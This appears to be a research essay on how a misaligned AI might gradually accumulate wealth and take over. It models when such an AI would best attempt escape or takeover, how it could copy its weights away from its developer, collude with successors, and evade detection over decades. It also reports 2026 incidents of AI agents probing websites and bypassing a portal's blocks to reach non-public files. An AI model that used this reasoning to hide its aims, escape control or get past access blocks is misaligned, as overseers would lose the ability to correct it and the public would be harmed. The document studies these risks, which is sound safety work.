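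The AI also has to care about results that far ahead. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour to gain power later, gives the example of a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but cannot escape for at least a year, so a plan to escape is useless to it. Carlsmith finds fairly weak support for the assumption, sometimes made in writing about this risk, that a model would value a distant result as much as an immediate one. Companies will want models that maximise profit over a year, but such models need not care about profit in 2080.

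An AI with modest goals would also have less reason to wait. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model that wanted at least one paperclip and could make a dozen today would gain little from a small chance of controlling the world later. So the slower the plan, the fewer misaligned AIs would have goals that made it worth choosing.

### Goals that change in training

Even an AI with a very long-term goal might not keep it, because developers often keep training a model and this could change its goals. An AI that expected to have different goals in five years would have less reason to accumulate money for its future self.

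A model may be able to protect its goals by doing well in training. If it already scores as highly as it can, there is no obvious reason for training to change those goals. *Scheming AIs* calls this the goal-guarding hypothesis. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, the model's goals stop changing once it starts to behave well for strategic reasons.

Carlsmith doubts the strong form and offers a thought experiment in which a long-lived altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. All that time, a machine adjusts his brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith suspects the altruist would come to love the details of good brick-stacking and might lose interest in giving the money away. If a model's skills and values are mixed together in the same way, training that improves the skills will also change the values.

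The researcher Katja Grace pointed out another difficulty. Once a model behaves well only as a strategy, its score no longer depends on its ultimate goal, so training could change its hidden goal from making paperclips to making staples without affecting the score. The model would still be misaligned, but it would no longer pursue its original goal. This matters mainly because a model that expected such a change would have less reason to wait.

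A model might accept a small change to its goals. A model that wants paperclips, for example, would presumably be fairly happy to hand over to one that wants blue paperclips. Behaving badly might also lead developers to change its goals even more. Carlsmith treats these as open questions and does not think they refute the goal-guarding story.

A slow plan is more exposed to harmful changes in the AI's goal, because the risk accumulates with each year of training. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of training has a 95% chance of leaving the goal close enough to the original. The goal would then stay close enough for 12 years about 54% of the time and for 58 years about 5% of the time.

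### When to act

An AI that can lose its chance by waiting has to decide when to stop. Suppose that an attempt after *t* years would succeed with probability 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ, where a higher *k* means that waiting helps more quickly. Suppose also that the AI loses its chance to act at a constant hazard rate *h*, perhaps because its developer retrains or replaces it, or because someone exposes it. The probability that it can still act after *t* years is e⁻ʰᵗ, so its overall chance of success is

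e⁻ʰᵗ × (1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ).

This is highest when

*t* = ln(1 + *k*/*h*) / *k*.

Before that point, waiting another month raises an attempt's chance of success by a larger percentage than it lowers the chance of still being able to make one. After that point, the reverse is true.

With *k* at 0.1 a year, a value invented for illustration, an AI that was sure to survive would have about a 10% chance of success after one year, 63% after ten and 86% after twenty. If *h* is 0.3 a year, an AI's best time to act is after about 2.9 years, and its overall chance of success is about 11%. If *h* is 0.02 a year, its best time to act is after about 18 years, and its overall chance rises to 58%.

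With the higher hazard rate, an AI that survived to its best moment to act would still fail three times out of four. Frequent replacement could therefore lead to more early, badly prepared attempts, which might give people warning shots that a patient AI would not. Getting warnings this way would be dangerous, because one attempt in four would succeed.

The formula probably overstates the chances of gradual capture. It assumes that waiting helps most at the beginning, whereas an accumulating AI gets most of its power near the end. If the AI had no chance of success until it completed the 12-year accumulation, it would have to last all 12 years. The probability of that is about 3% with *h* at 0.3 and 79% with *h* at 0.02. For the 58-year version, the probabilities are roughly one in 36 million and 31%.

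A real AI might also misjudge *k* or *h* and act at the wrong time. The calculation shows what would serve its goals best, which is only a rough guide to what it would do.

### How quickly models disappear

Commercial data can give a rough idea of *h*. Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts even tiny improvements as a change of leader, so some leads would be longer under a stricter rule.

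If an AI could act only while it was the world's most capable model, a median of seven weeks in first place would imply an *h* of about 5 a year. But a model can remain useful and widely available after it loses first place. Retirement, when the developer stops serving a model to customers, is a better measure of when its opportunities end.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 11 retired Claude versions with a date in their names. Counting from those dates, they lasted 12 to 25 months, averaging just under 16. That average gives an *h* of about 0.75 a year, more than twice the 0.3 in the example. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first Project Vend shop, lasted exactly 12 months.

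OpenAI keeps some models for longer. It scheduled GPT-5 to shut down in December 2026, about 16 months after release, and o3 to shut down about 20 months after release. Versions of GPT-4o from 2024 were due to last until January 2027. OpenAI may also let some customers pay for continued access to a model after its shutdown date.

People who depend on a model can delay its removal. OpenAI (2026) explained that it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT during the release of GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time. It withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026, so the users had gained about six months with a chatbot they liked. A hospital that could not operate without a model might gain much more time, but it would also have a strong reason to prepare a replacement. Other models have been withdrawn with less protest. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records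 that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its November 2025 release, though developers could still use it.

An AI model's retirement is not always final. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models. After retiring Claude Opus 3, it kept the model accessible and gave it a place to publish essays. Anthropic says it cannot keep every model accessible because the cost rises with each one it serves. A stored model might run again one day, but until then it could not manage a company or advise a minister.

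A constant hazard rate is also a simplification, because companies announce retirements in advance. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models, and OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available ones unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. If a model knew its retirement date and nothing else threatened it, its best time to act would be just before that date. With *k* at 0.1 and a life of 16 months, an attempt on the last day would have about a 12% chance of success.

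### Successors that share the goal

Retirement would matter much less if the next model had the same goal. Carlsmith uses an example from 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical. In it, GPT-6 is misaligned but cannot escape, while GPT-8, due two years later, will be able to. If GPT-6 protects its goal during its own training, that does not give GPT-8 the same goal. GPT-6 would have to influence the training of GPT-7, which would have to do the same for GPT-8. Each would need to know how to pass on the goal and get a chance to do so despite monitoring.

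The goals might also match without any effort. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith expects successive generations of models to have values much closer to each other's than to a human's, because they share so much of their design and training data. He finds this possibility especially worrying, but adds that different training might push models' goals far apart. He offers no measurement that would settle the question.

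AIs with different goals could try to make a deal instead. GPT-6 might hide a weakness in some software for GPT-8 to use, in return for a share of the power later. But by the time GPT-8 could repay GPT-6, it would have no need to. Some writers think advanced AIs could find reasons to keep such bargains anyway. Carlsmith considers this speculative, at least for models only somewhat more capable than people.

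If each successor has the same chance, *c*, of carrying on the plan, retirement ends the plan at a rate of *h* × (1 − *c*). The table uses the retirement rate of 0.75, again with the invented *k* of 0.1.

| What ends the plan | Hazard rate per year | Best time to act | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing first place on Epoch AI's index | About 5 | 10 weeks | 0.7% |
| Retirement | 0.75 | 15 months | 5% |
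| Retirement, if 60% of successors carry on | 0.3 | 2.9 years | 11% |
| Retirement, if just over 97% of successors carry on | 0.02 | 18 years | 58% |

The patient AI in the last row needs almost every successor to share its goal. That is plausible if the goal comes from something all the models have in common, such as a flawed training method. It is much less plausible if each generation gets its goals partly by accident, or if developers notice a problem in one model and fix it in the next.

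### Assets outside the developer's control

A company would still have its money after a developer retired the model that managed it. The owners would hire another manager, and if they chose a model with different goals, the first AI would have spent years enriching someone else. If the first AI had kept cryptocurrency in a wallet whose key only it could use, the coins might be left with nobody able to spend them.

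An AI could avoid retirement if it copied its weights to servers that its developer did not control. It would need enough income to pay for the servers, and it could still be discovered, but its developer could no longer retrain it or shut it down by discontinuing the model. An escaped copy might have a hazard rate low enough for a plan lasting decades.

An escaped AI would also fall behind newer models. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and led the table when it came out in August 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161 the following April. By June 2026, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had scored about 153, slightly above GPT-5, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Within a year, a copy of GPT-5 that escaped on its release date would have been competing with free software of about the same ability, and would have struggled to keep growing faster than everyone else.

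The escaped AI could try to keep its lead by improving itself, but retraining itself would carry the same risk of changing its goals as being retrained by its developer, unless it understood its own workings well enough to prevent that. If it left itself unchanged, it would keep its goals but lose its lead. This dilemma seems a more serious obstacle to a 50-year plan than boredom or old age, and it would probably disappear only if AIs learned to pass on their goals reliably.

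### Would fast growth help?

AI might speed up economic growth so much that a "slow" plan would take only a few years. General growth would not be enough, because the time needed depends on how much faster the AI's wealth grows than everyone else's. If everyone's wealth doubled every year, including the AI's, its share would stay the same.

But if all growth sped up, the gap between the AI's growth rate and everyone else's might widen. Suppose the AI's wealth grows at 26% a year and everyone else's at 6%. If both rates became five times as high, the gap would rise from 20 points to 100, and the time the AI needed to reach 10% of total wealth would fall from 58 years to 12. *Scheming AIs* makes the related point that if AI progress is very fast, an opportunity to escape may come soon enough to interest even a model that cares only about the next year or two.

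Faster progress would probably also bring faster replacement. endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases, dates OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol to 17 November, seven weeks later. If accumulation and replacement both became five times as fast, the AI would finish in a fifth of the time but would have to survive the same number of replacements, so its chance of lasting to the end would not change.

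The AI would gain if accumulation sped up but the checks that could stop it did not. Some of these checks operate on human timescales. Courts take years to decide large cases, governments face elections every few years, and the hypothetical regulator would still need time to train 260 new caseworkers. With a growth gap of 300 percentage points, an AI could go from one millionth of the world's wealth to 10% in under four years, which is less than a five-year parliamentary term.

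## How rivals limit accumulation

An AI's share of the world's wealth rises only while its wealth grows faster than that of other companies, governments and AIs. Many of these rivals can buy the same chips, hire the same people and use similar models. To keep growing even 20 percentage points faster than they do, the AI would need an advantage that they failed to match for decades.

### Copying what works

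Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes the idea that whenever a misaligned AI has a strategy for influencing the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means money, computing power and other things that help with almost any goal. If the assumption holds, misaligned AIs that started with 1% of the world's resources would end up with roughly 1% of the influence.

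The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy herself. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

Businesses take time to copy a rival's methods. Suppose an AI finds a method that makes its wealth grow 20 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and rivals copy it after two years. The ratio of its wealth to everyone else's would rise by about half and then stop rising. The AI would need about 29 such methods to get from one millionth of the world's wealth to 10%. If it found one every five years, that would take more than 140 years, compared with 58 if rivals never copied the first one.

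Gradual capture gives competitors time to copy a profitable company, which a successful sudden strike would not. They can study its products and prices, hire away its staff and rent the same model.

The assumption can fail in several ways. For example, it may be easier to train an AI to pursue something measurable, such as profit, than to give people what they would want on reflection. The wealth of people who insisted on well-aligned AIs might then grow more slowly. A small difference in growth rates would matter little at first, though. If an AI started with one millionth of the world's wealth, and its wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it would need about 580 years to reach 10%.

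Other differences are harder to express as a growth rate. People need food and clean air, so they cannot copy a strategy that puts these at risk. An AI that minded destruction less than people do could get concessions by threatening to cause it. The AI might also persuade people to stop competing.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised another problem in the comments under Christiano's post. An AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the user could give a broad instruction, for example to make money and keep the user in control of it. Dai thought this instruction was much broader than the narrow tasks Christiano had described when arguing that such an AI would be safe.

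Dai's objection seems important for gradual capture because a broad instruction would make an AI more competitive but would also make it harder for its user to notice if the AI served some other goal. Christiano himself worried that people might give resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

### Taking from the weakest first

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that wants resources to make paperclips and must build up the power to take them. The model is set in a "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. The AI starts with no resources or strength. It can spend resources on becoming stronger, for example through better weapons or better ways of trading.

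The AI takes from the weakest holders first and uses the proceeds to become strong enough for the next. Let *W*(*y*) be the total held by everyone with strength below *y*, and *c*(*y*) the total cost of reaching strength *y*. The AI can go further only if

*W*(*y*) > *c*(*y* + d*y*),

where d*y* is the next small increase in strength. The first step has to be free, because the AI has nothing to pay for it with. After that, if each increase in strength always brings in more than it costs, the AI ends up with everything.

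Gans assumes very small steps. Larger ones can stop an AI even when every step would be profitable, as this invented example shows.

| Holders, weakest first | Resources they hold | AI's total takings afterwards | Total cost of the strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Second | $2 billion | $3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third | $4 billion | $7 billion | $2 billion |
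| Fourth | $8 billion | $15 billion | $9 billion |
| Fifth | $16 billion | $31 billion | $17 billion |

After three steps the AI has taken $7 billion, but the strength it needs to take from the fourth group costs $9 billion in total. It gets stuck there, even though the fourth step would bring in $8 billion for an extra $7 billion in spending and the fifth would be more profitable still. A loan could get it past this point, so it matters whether investors would finance an AI-run company's expansion.

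The model leaves out most of what rivals do. It has only one AI, and the other holders never become stronger or form coalitions. If the second and third groups in the example agreed to defend each other, and beating them together took $3 billion of strength, the AI would never get past its first $1 billion.

People already have coalitions of this kind. A shopkeeper is weak alone, but anyone who robs her faces police and courts funded by other people's taxes. An AI that wanted to take from the weakest first would therefore have to stay within the law or weaken the institutions that enforce it. Capturing those institutions could also break up a coalition that the AI was too weak to defeat.

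### Subordinates an AI could not control

Gans also argues that an AI might choose not to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful takes a specialist in accumulating power. This specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use resources for its own goal. Switching it on would leave the paperclip AI with no paperclips, so the paperclip AI would never do so. It would still create research AIs, because it could withhold resources from them.

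Giving the specialist a better goal might not help. Suppose the paperclip AI told it to gather resources, hand them over and stop. The specialist could never be quite sure it had finished, and being switched off is irreversible, so it might keep accumulating resources just in case.

The result depends on the first assumption, as Gans acknowledges. If an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal, the danger remains. An AI can also use copies of itself, which might share its goal and would be less likely to turn on it. Gans's argument applies better to an AI that needs a more capable successor, which might have a different goal.

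It also assumes that betrayal is certain. An AI that thought its subordinate had a 70% chance of staying loyal might accept the risk if it expected to gain enough, just as people are now taking a similar risk with AI.

### Why customers might not switch

To accumulate wealth, a misaligned AI would have to keep some of what it earned for its own purposes. Customers should then prefer an AI that worked equally well and kept nothing. Developers would have a strong reason to offer one, and training a model to behave differently is easier than changing the preferences of a human workforce.

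Competition limits how much an AI can keep for itself. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra's average final balance was about $4,300 higher than Claude Opus 5's. Neither model kept any of the money, but suppose GPT-6 Astra did and the owner's only alternative was an Opus 5 that kept nothing. GPT-6 Astra could keep up to about $4,300, or 28% of its total, before the owner would do better to switch. The most an AI can keep therefore depends on how far it outperforms the best honest alternative.

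There might be no perfectly honest alternative. People would probably try to build one, but they might settle for an AI that was good enough, especially if it brought medical advances and higher incomes quickly. If every model on the market were slightly misaligned, switching would only change which one took a share.

How much influence people lose depends on whether the loss happens once or continues. To use invented figures, a single 10% loss would leave people with 90% of their influence, but losing 2% of what remained every year would leave them with about 36% after 50 years. Better AIs could end the losses by helping people align the next ones, and competition between easily copied AIs should push their earnings down towards the cost of running them. Competition would have less effect on wealth that an AI had already saved.

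Customers may also disagree about whether there is a problem, because each of the AI's steps could have an ordinary explanation. The AI could make itself useful to one political party or country and rely on that group to defend it. Some customers would switch to a rival anyway, but an AI with enough loyal customers could survive without the rest. If AIs became legal persons, people might no longer be allowed to retire an unsatisfactory one, although they could still stop buying its services.

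### Rivalry and a stake in human output

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) considers a misaligned AI that wants zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. It buys as long as humans can punish theft and would rather do so than accept the loss. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

First, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas and humans can move there. The AI can steal everything once, and then earn little after people leave, or it can "skim" a smaller amount every year. Let *S* be the gain from stealing everything, *T* the yearly gain from skimming and *s* the yearly gain after people have left. The discount factor *δ* is the value the AI places on a gain next year, as a fraction of the same gain now. The AI skims if

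*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With invented values of 100 for *S*, 40 for *T* and 10 for *s*, the AI skims if *δ* is at least two-thirds and steals if it is less patient.

In the next case, humans cannot switch to a rival AI, perhaps because the AIs collude. The AI still has reason to leave them something, because people who expect to lose everything produce less. The same inequality applies, with a tax replacing skimming. Thompson calls such an AI a "rational autocrat" and accepts that this reasoning could also describe a slave-owner who keeps his slaves healthy because they produce more.

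In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. Unless it pays in advance, humans can produce just enough to live on, leaving no zinc for it to steal. Thompson describes humanity's position as worse in each successive case, although a patient enough AI pays the full price in the last one. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that humans can neither punish nor escape.

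This is encouraging about theft but much less so about capture. An AI that taxed people forever and that they could never remove would already have taken over. Gradual capture also suits patient AIs, the ones that would tax rather than steal, so it might lead to mild but permanent exploitation.

The model also assumes that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that the AI gains more from people who keep their property than it could earn after robbing them. If an AI could seize farmland worth 100 and earn 8 a year from it, but would get only 5 a year by taxing the farmers, it would gain more from stealing both immediately and in every later year. It would therefore steal however much it valued future income. Thompson replies that even a superior AI might leave simple work to humans because it had more valuable work to do. That would protect people only if their work was worth more to the AI than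 the land and energy they used.

### What a contested AI ends up with

Rivals reduce what an AI gains from influence as well as from trade. Suppose several companies lobby for a licensing rule worth $1 billion to the winner. In economists' simplest model of such a contest, each company's chance of winning is proportional to its spending. With *n* equal companies, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize and gains an average of 1/*n*² after that spending. Two companies would each gain an average of $250 million. Five would spend $800 million in total, leaving each with an average gain of $40 million.

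An AI in this position might become a prosperous company with some political influence and never get close to control. This seems likely if good strategies spread quickly and customers have honest alternatives.

Competition among AIs limits only how far each can get ahead of the others. Twenty misaligned AIs with equal resources might never get ahead of one another, but all of them could still accumulate wealth faster than people do. If they started with 1% of the world's wealth between them, and their wealth grew 20 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would hold half of the total after about 23 years. Competition would protect people in this case only if enough of the AIs were working for them.

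### Would legal rights keep the peace?

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor and philosopher Salib and Goldstein, proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Under present law, they argue, humans and a capable misaligned AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking no matter what the other does. In their model, each side's payoff is 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. So both attack, even though both would be better off if neither did.

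A contract not to attack would not solve this, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power, are easier to enforce. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it would gain from a successful attack. The two sides would still need to trust each other to some extent, since an AI that expected an attack would do better to strike first.

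Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is only partly true. If an AI made one trade a day and faced the retirement rate of 0.75 a year estimated earlier, all its future trades would be worth only about 1,460, so it would still prefer to attack. Ten trades a day would be worth about 14,600. The proposed rights might also help by making it harder to destroy an AI, but a right to make contracts would not guarantee peace by itself.

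Peace may also leave people with much less than they have now. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives them more than that. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 76% and humans would expect 4%, so both sides would prefer any deal that gave humans between 4% and 24%. If the AI could win almost certainly while destroying very little, it would have no reason to offer humans more than a tiny share.

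Humans own nearly everything today, so even the best of these deals would be a large loss unless total wealth grew enough to make up for it. For example, a quarter of an economy five times as large would be more than people have now. But people would need to keep the land and energy they depend on, and they would have little protection if the AI later became stronger and tried to renegotiate.

With these rights, an AI that could earn a secure income lawfully would have less reason to attack, as Barnett also argues. But legal title would also remove an obstacle to gradual capture, because today an owner can withdraw an AI's profits or replace it. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could help some AIs become dangerous. They would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves. They also suggest banning AIs from buying weapons or political influence and requiring them to report how they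 use computing power. The ban on buying influence might be the hardest of these to enforce, because an AI could work through companies with human directors.

### When rivals might combine

AIs that compete with each other could also cooperate against humans, who often have more to take than any single AI does. Suppose three AIs hold 5%, 10% and 15% of the world's resources and humans hold 70%. If the AIs took everything from humans and divided it equally, the weakest AI's share would rise from 5% to about 28%.

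The weakest AI should still hesitate. After a takeover left humans with nothing, it would be the weakest party, and the other two AIs would hold about 72% between them. Before the takeover, it could ally with humans, who would want its help against the stronger AIs. It would therefore join the other two only if it trusted them to keep the agreement or expected them to win without it.

Copies of one model may reach such agreements more easily than models from different developers. In the business simulations, two copies of GPT-6 Astra cooperated in fraud every time, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed to rival models. These were small commercial deals, so they are weak evidence about a conspiracy to take power, but they suggest that using models from several developers would make such a conspiracy harder. Using several developers' models would help less if those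 models happened to share goals.

Human coalitions have similar difficulties. The large banks that restricted AI agents shared a commercial interest in doing so, but governments would find it harder to act together, because a country that allowed a powerful AI to operate might gain investment or military help that its neighbours had refused. Colonial powers often conquered countries with the help of local allies, and an AI could probably find people who expected to do better on its side.

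People could try to divide AIs in the same way. A government might promise computing power or money to any AI that exposed a plot by the others. An AI would have reason to doubt the promise, since it could not sue if the government broke it. Giving AIs a limited right to enforce contracts might make such promises more credible, and so make the AIs less able to trust each other.

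## How the chance of detection grows with time

A misaligned AI that kept pace with its rivals would still have to hide its aims. If people learned of them, its developer could retrain it and courts could freeze its companies' accounts. A slow plan gives people more years to find out.

### How small risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate from exposure alone is 5% a year. The plan then has a 95% chance of staying hidden for one year and about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) of staying hidden for two. Over 20 years the chance is

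0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

So exposure is unlikely in any one year but likely over the whole period.

A hazard of 5% a year is small compared with the retirement rate for commercial models, which is about 0.75 a year. The hazard matters most when retirement can no longer stop an AI, either because the AI has escaped its developer's control or because its successors share its goal.

If several AIs accumulate power separately, the chance that at least one stays hidden could be higher, even without a common plan. If four such AIs each faced an independent 5% chance of detection each year, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one stayed hidden for 20 years. In practice, the discovery of one would probably make people look for others.

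The hazard need not stay constant. If *h*(*u*) is the hazard at time *u*, the chance that the plan is still hidden at time *t* is

e^(−*H*(*t*)), where *H*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*.

*H* is the cumulative hazard, the total risk of detection the plan has faced so far. Two plans with the same *H* are equally likely to have gone undetected, whatever the order of the risks.

The hazard would probably rise at first. Every new employee might notice something, and every failed company leaves records for its creditors to read. In the earlier example of 50 ventures, the AI would expect 35 to fail. It could easily afford the financial losses, but if each failure had a 2% chance of exposing the plan, it would have only about a 49% chance of getting through all 35 undetected.

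The hazard might fall later if the AI gained influence over the people and systems that check on it, as happened when the hypothetical regulator let the AI audit its own decisions. The table compares four invented cases, all starting at 5% a year.

| Hazard rate (invented) | Still hidden after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| Rises by half a percentage point a year | 47% | 13% | 0.2% |
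| Falls by a tenth of its value each year | 72% | 64% | 61% |
| Rises by half a point a year for ten years, then falls by a quarter of its value each year | 47% | 36% | 35% |

If the yearly chance of detection rises steadily, someone will almost certainly expose the plan eventually. But if it falls by a tenth each year, the total risk levels off, leaving about a 60% chance that nobody ever exposes the plan.

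If the yearly chance of detection rises and then falls, the total chance over 20 years can be the same 36% as with a constant yearly chance, but much more of it comes in the early years. By the twentieth year, the chance is down to about 0.5% a year. People would have their best chance of finding the plan in the first decade or so, when the AI would probably own very little and have given them little reason to look.

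### From noticing an act to removing the AI

"Exposure" covers several events that can happen years apart. Someone has to notice an act, trace it to the AI, recognise it as part of a larger pattern, and then remove the AI from its position.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that over 20 years there is a 90% chance that someone notices at least one suspicious act. If someone does, there is a 70% chance that investigators trace it to the AI. If they trace it, there is a 40% chance that they recognise a pattern, and if they recognise one, a 50% chance that they remove the AI. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 13% chance that the AI is removed. An AI could therefore be very likely to attract suspicion at some point and still have an 87% chance of keeping its position.

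Attributing an attack can take days even when it is as obvious as July's on Hugging Face, and sometimes investigators cannot do it at all. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* describes three other episodes from May and June 2026 in which agents probed websites for weaknesses, apparently without breaking in. The research organisation Transluce found all three but could directly link only two to a group of agents attributed to OpenAI.

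To recognise a pattern, someone has to see many cases together, and a bank and a ministry that each catch one odd decision may never tell each other. Whether the AI is then removed depends on how disruptive removal would be, and it may have become much more disruptive during the investigation.

The delays matter as well as the probabilities. If noticing, tracing and recognising took a year each, an AI whose wealth doubled every year would be eight times as rich by the time anyone tried to remove it.

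### How long people can keep a secret

There is no record of an AI hiding a plan for decades, so the closest evidence comes from people. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group can keep a secret. Each person who knows it has a small chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If *N* people know, the hazard rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

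which rises with every person who learns the secret.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
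| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest leak rate, which favors the conspirators. At that rate, a group that wants to keep its chance of exposure below 5% can have at most 2,531 members if it must keep the secret for five years, 628 for 20 years or 125 for a century. At the FBI's leak rate, the limit for 20 years would be about 10 people. At the lowest leak rate, the invented hazard of 5% a year would correspond to roughly 13,000 people knowing the secret, and at the highest, to 215.

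A secret can come out much sooner when more people know it. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the low leak rate to an imaginary plot to fake the pandemic. If only the 52,765 staff of various public health bodies were involved, the chance of exposure would reach 50% after 171 weeks. If the scientists publishing research on the disease were also involved, the number of people in the plot would grow so quickly that the chance would reach 50% after only 50 weeks.

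The 2016 paper mistakenly multiplied the current hazard by the whole time elapsed, even where the hazard had been different earlier. As a result, the chance that a secret had already come out seemed to fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) used the cumulative hazard instead. His main estimates stayed the same because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the handling editor had called the original analysis conservative, while a reader questioned a method whose conclusions could stay the same despite such a large mistake.

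The more serious criticism concerns the data. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out that nobody knows how many conspiracies are still secret, so three exposed ones cannot show what usually happens. The three are also very different. In the Tuskegee study, for example, researchers deceived the patients but openly published their results in scientific journals. Hagen also objects to counting whole workforces as conspirators. For a faked moon landing, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, but Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred would have been in a position to reveal the truth.

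These problems partly offset each other, because leaving out the secrets that survived makes the estimated leak rate too high, while counting employees who knew nothing makes it too low. Grimes chose large employee counts to keep the estimate low. It is hard to say which error is bigger.

The main difficulty in applying Grimes's model to gradual capture is estimating *N*, the number of people who know about the plan. Lawyers, drivers and directors could do ordinary work for an AI's companies without suspecting anything, so *N* might be close to zero even if the AI employed thousands of people. The model would then give almost no risk of exposure, because it leaves out discovery by outsiders. An AI would probably have more to fear from auditors, competitors and researchers who test AI models than from whistleblowers on its staff.

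Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, adds that a conspiracy may need secrecy only until it has achieved its purpose. A government that learned the whole truth thirty years into a gradual capture might be unable to do anything about it. People who do talk may also not be believed. An employee who told a newspaper that her company's software was trying to take over the country would need very good evidence.

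People's willingness to talk can also change suddenly. In *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2022) notes that revealing a secret might be punished under one government and rewarded under the next. A well-paid director of an AI-run company might say nothing for years, then go to the police when a new law protects witnesses. An AI's hazard rate could therefore jump after an election, even if the AI had done nothing new.

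### Fraud that nobody detects

Studies of exposed secrets cannot count the ones that stay hidden, but the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen let three economists estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies before it collapsed following the 2001 scandal at the energy company Enron. Those companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors became suspicious of them.

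*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared how often frauds that had begun before this extra scrutiny came to light among Andersen's former clients and among other companies. To use invented figures, if investigators found fraud at 9% of the former clients and 3% of the others, and both groups had been equally likely to cheat, then ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of the frauds. The share might be lower, because even the extra scrutiny would miss some.

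Dyck and colleagues estimate that about one-third of corporate frauds are detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), and that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent. The method also depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports.

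The estimate gives the share of frauds that people detect, not how quickly they detect them, so it does not supply an annual hazard rate. It still suggests that a lot of fraud can stay hidden, even at large companies with professional auditors and shareholders who had a reason to sue if they lost money. A plan made up mostly of lawful purchases would give investigators less to find.

But detection also roughly tripled when people had a reason to look harder. An AI that had stayed hidden for years under ordinary scrutiny might be discovered because of a scandal at another company.

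### How long discovery took in 2026

In a similar case in June 2026, an internal OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the Medicare health scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the model found a way around the portal's repeated blocks. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records. The company discovered the access in August, after the attack on Hugging Face led it to review its models' earlier activity.

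OpenAI took almost another month to tell the victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The staff read the message on 11 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency four days later and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

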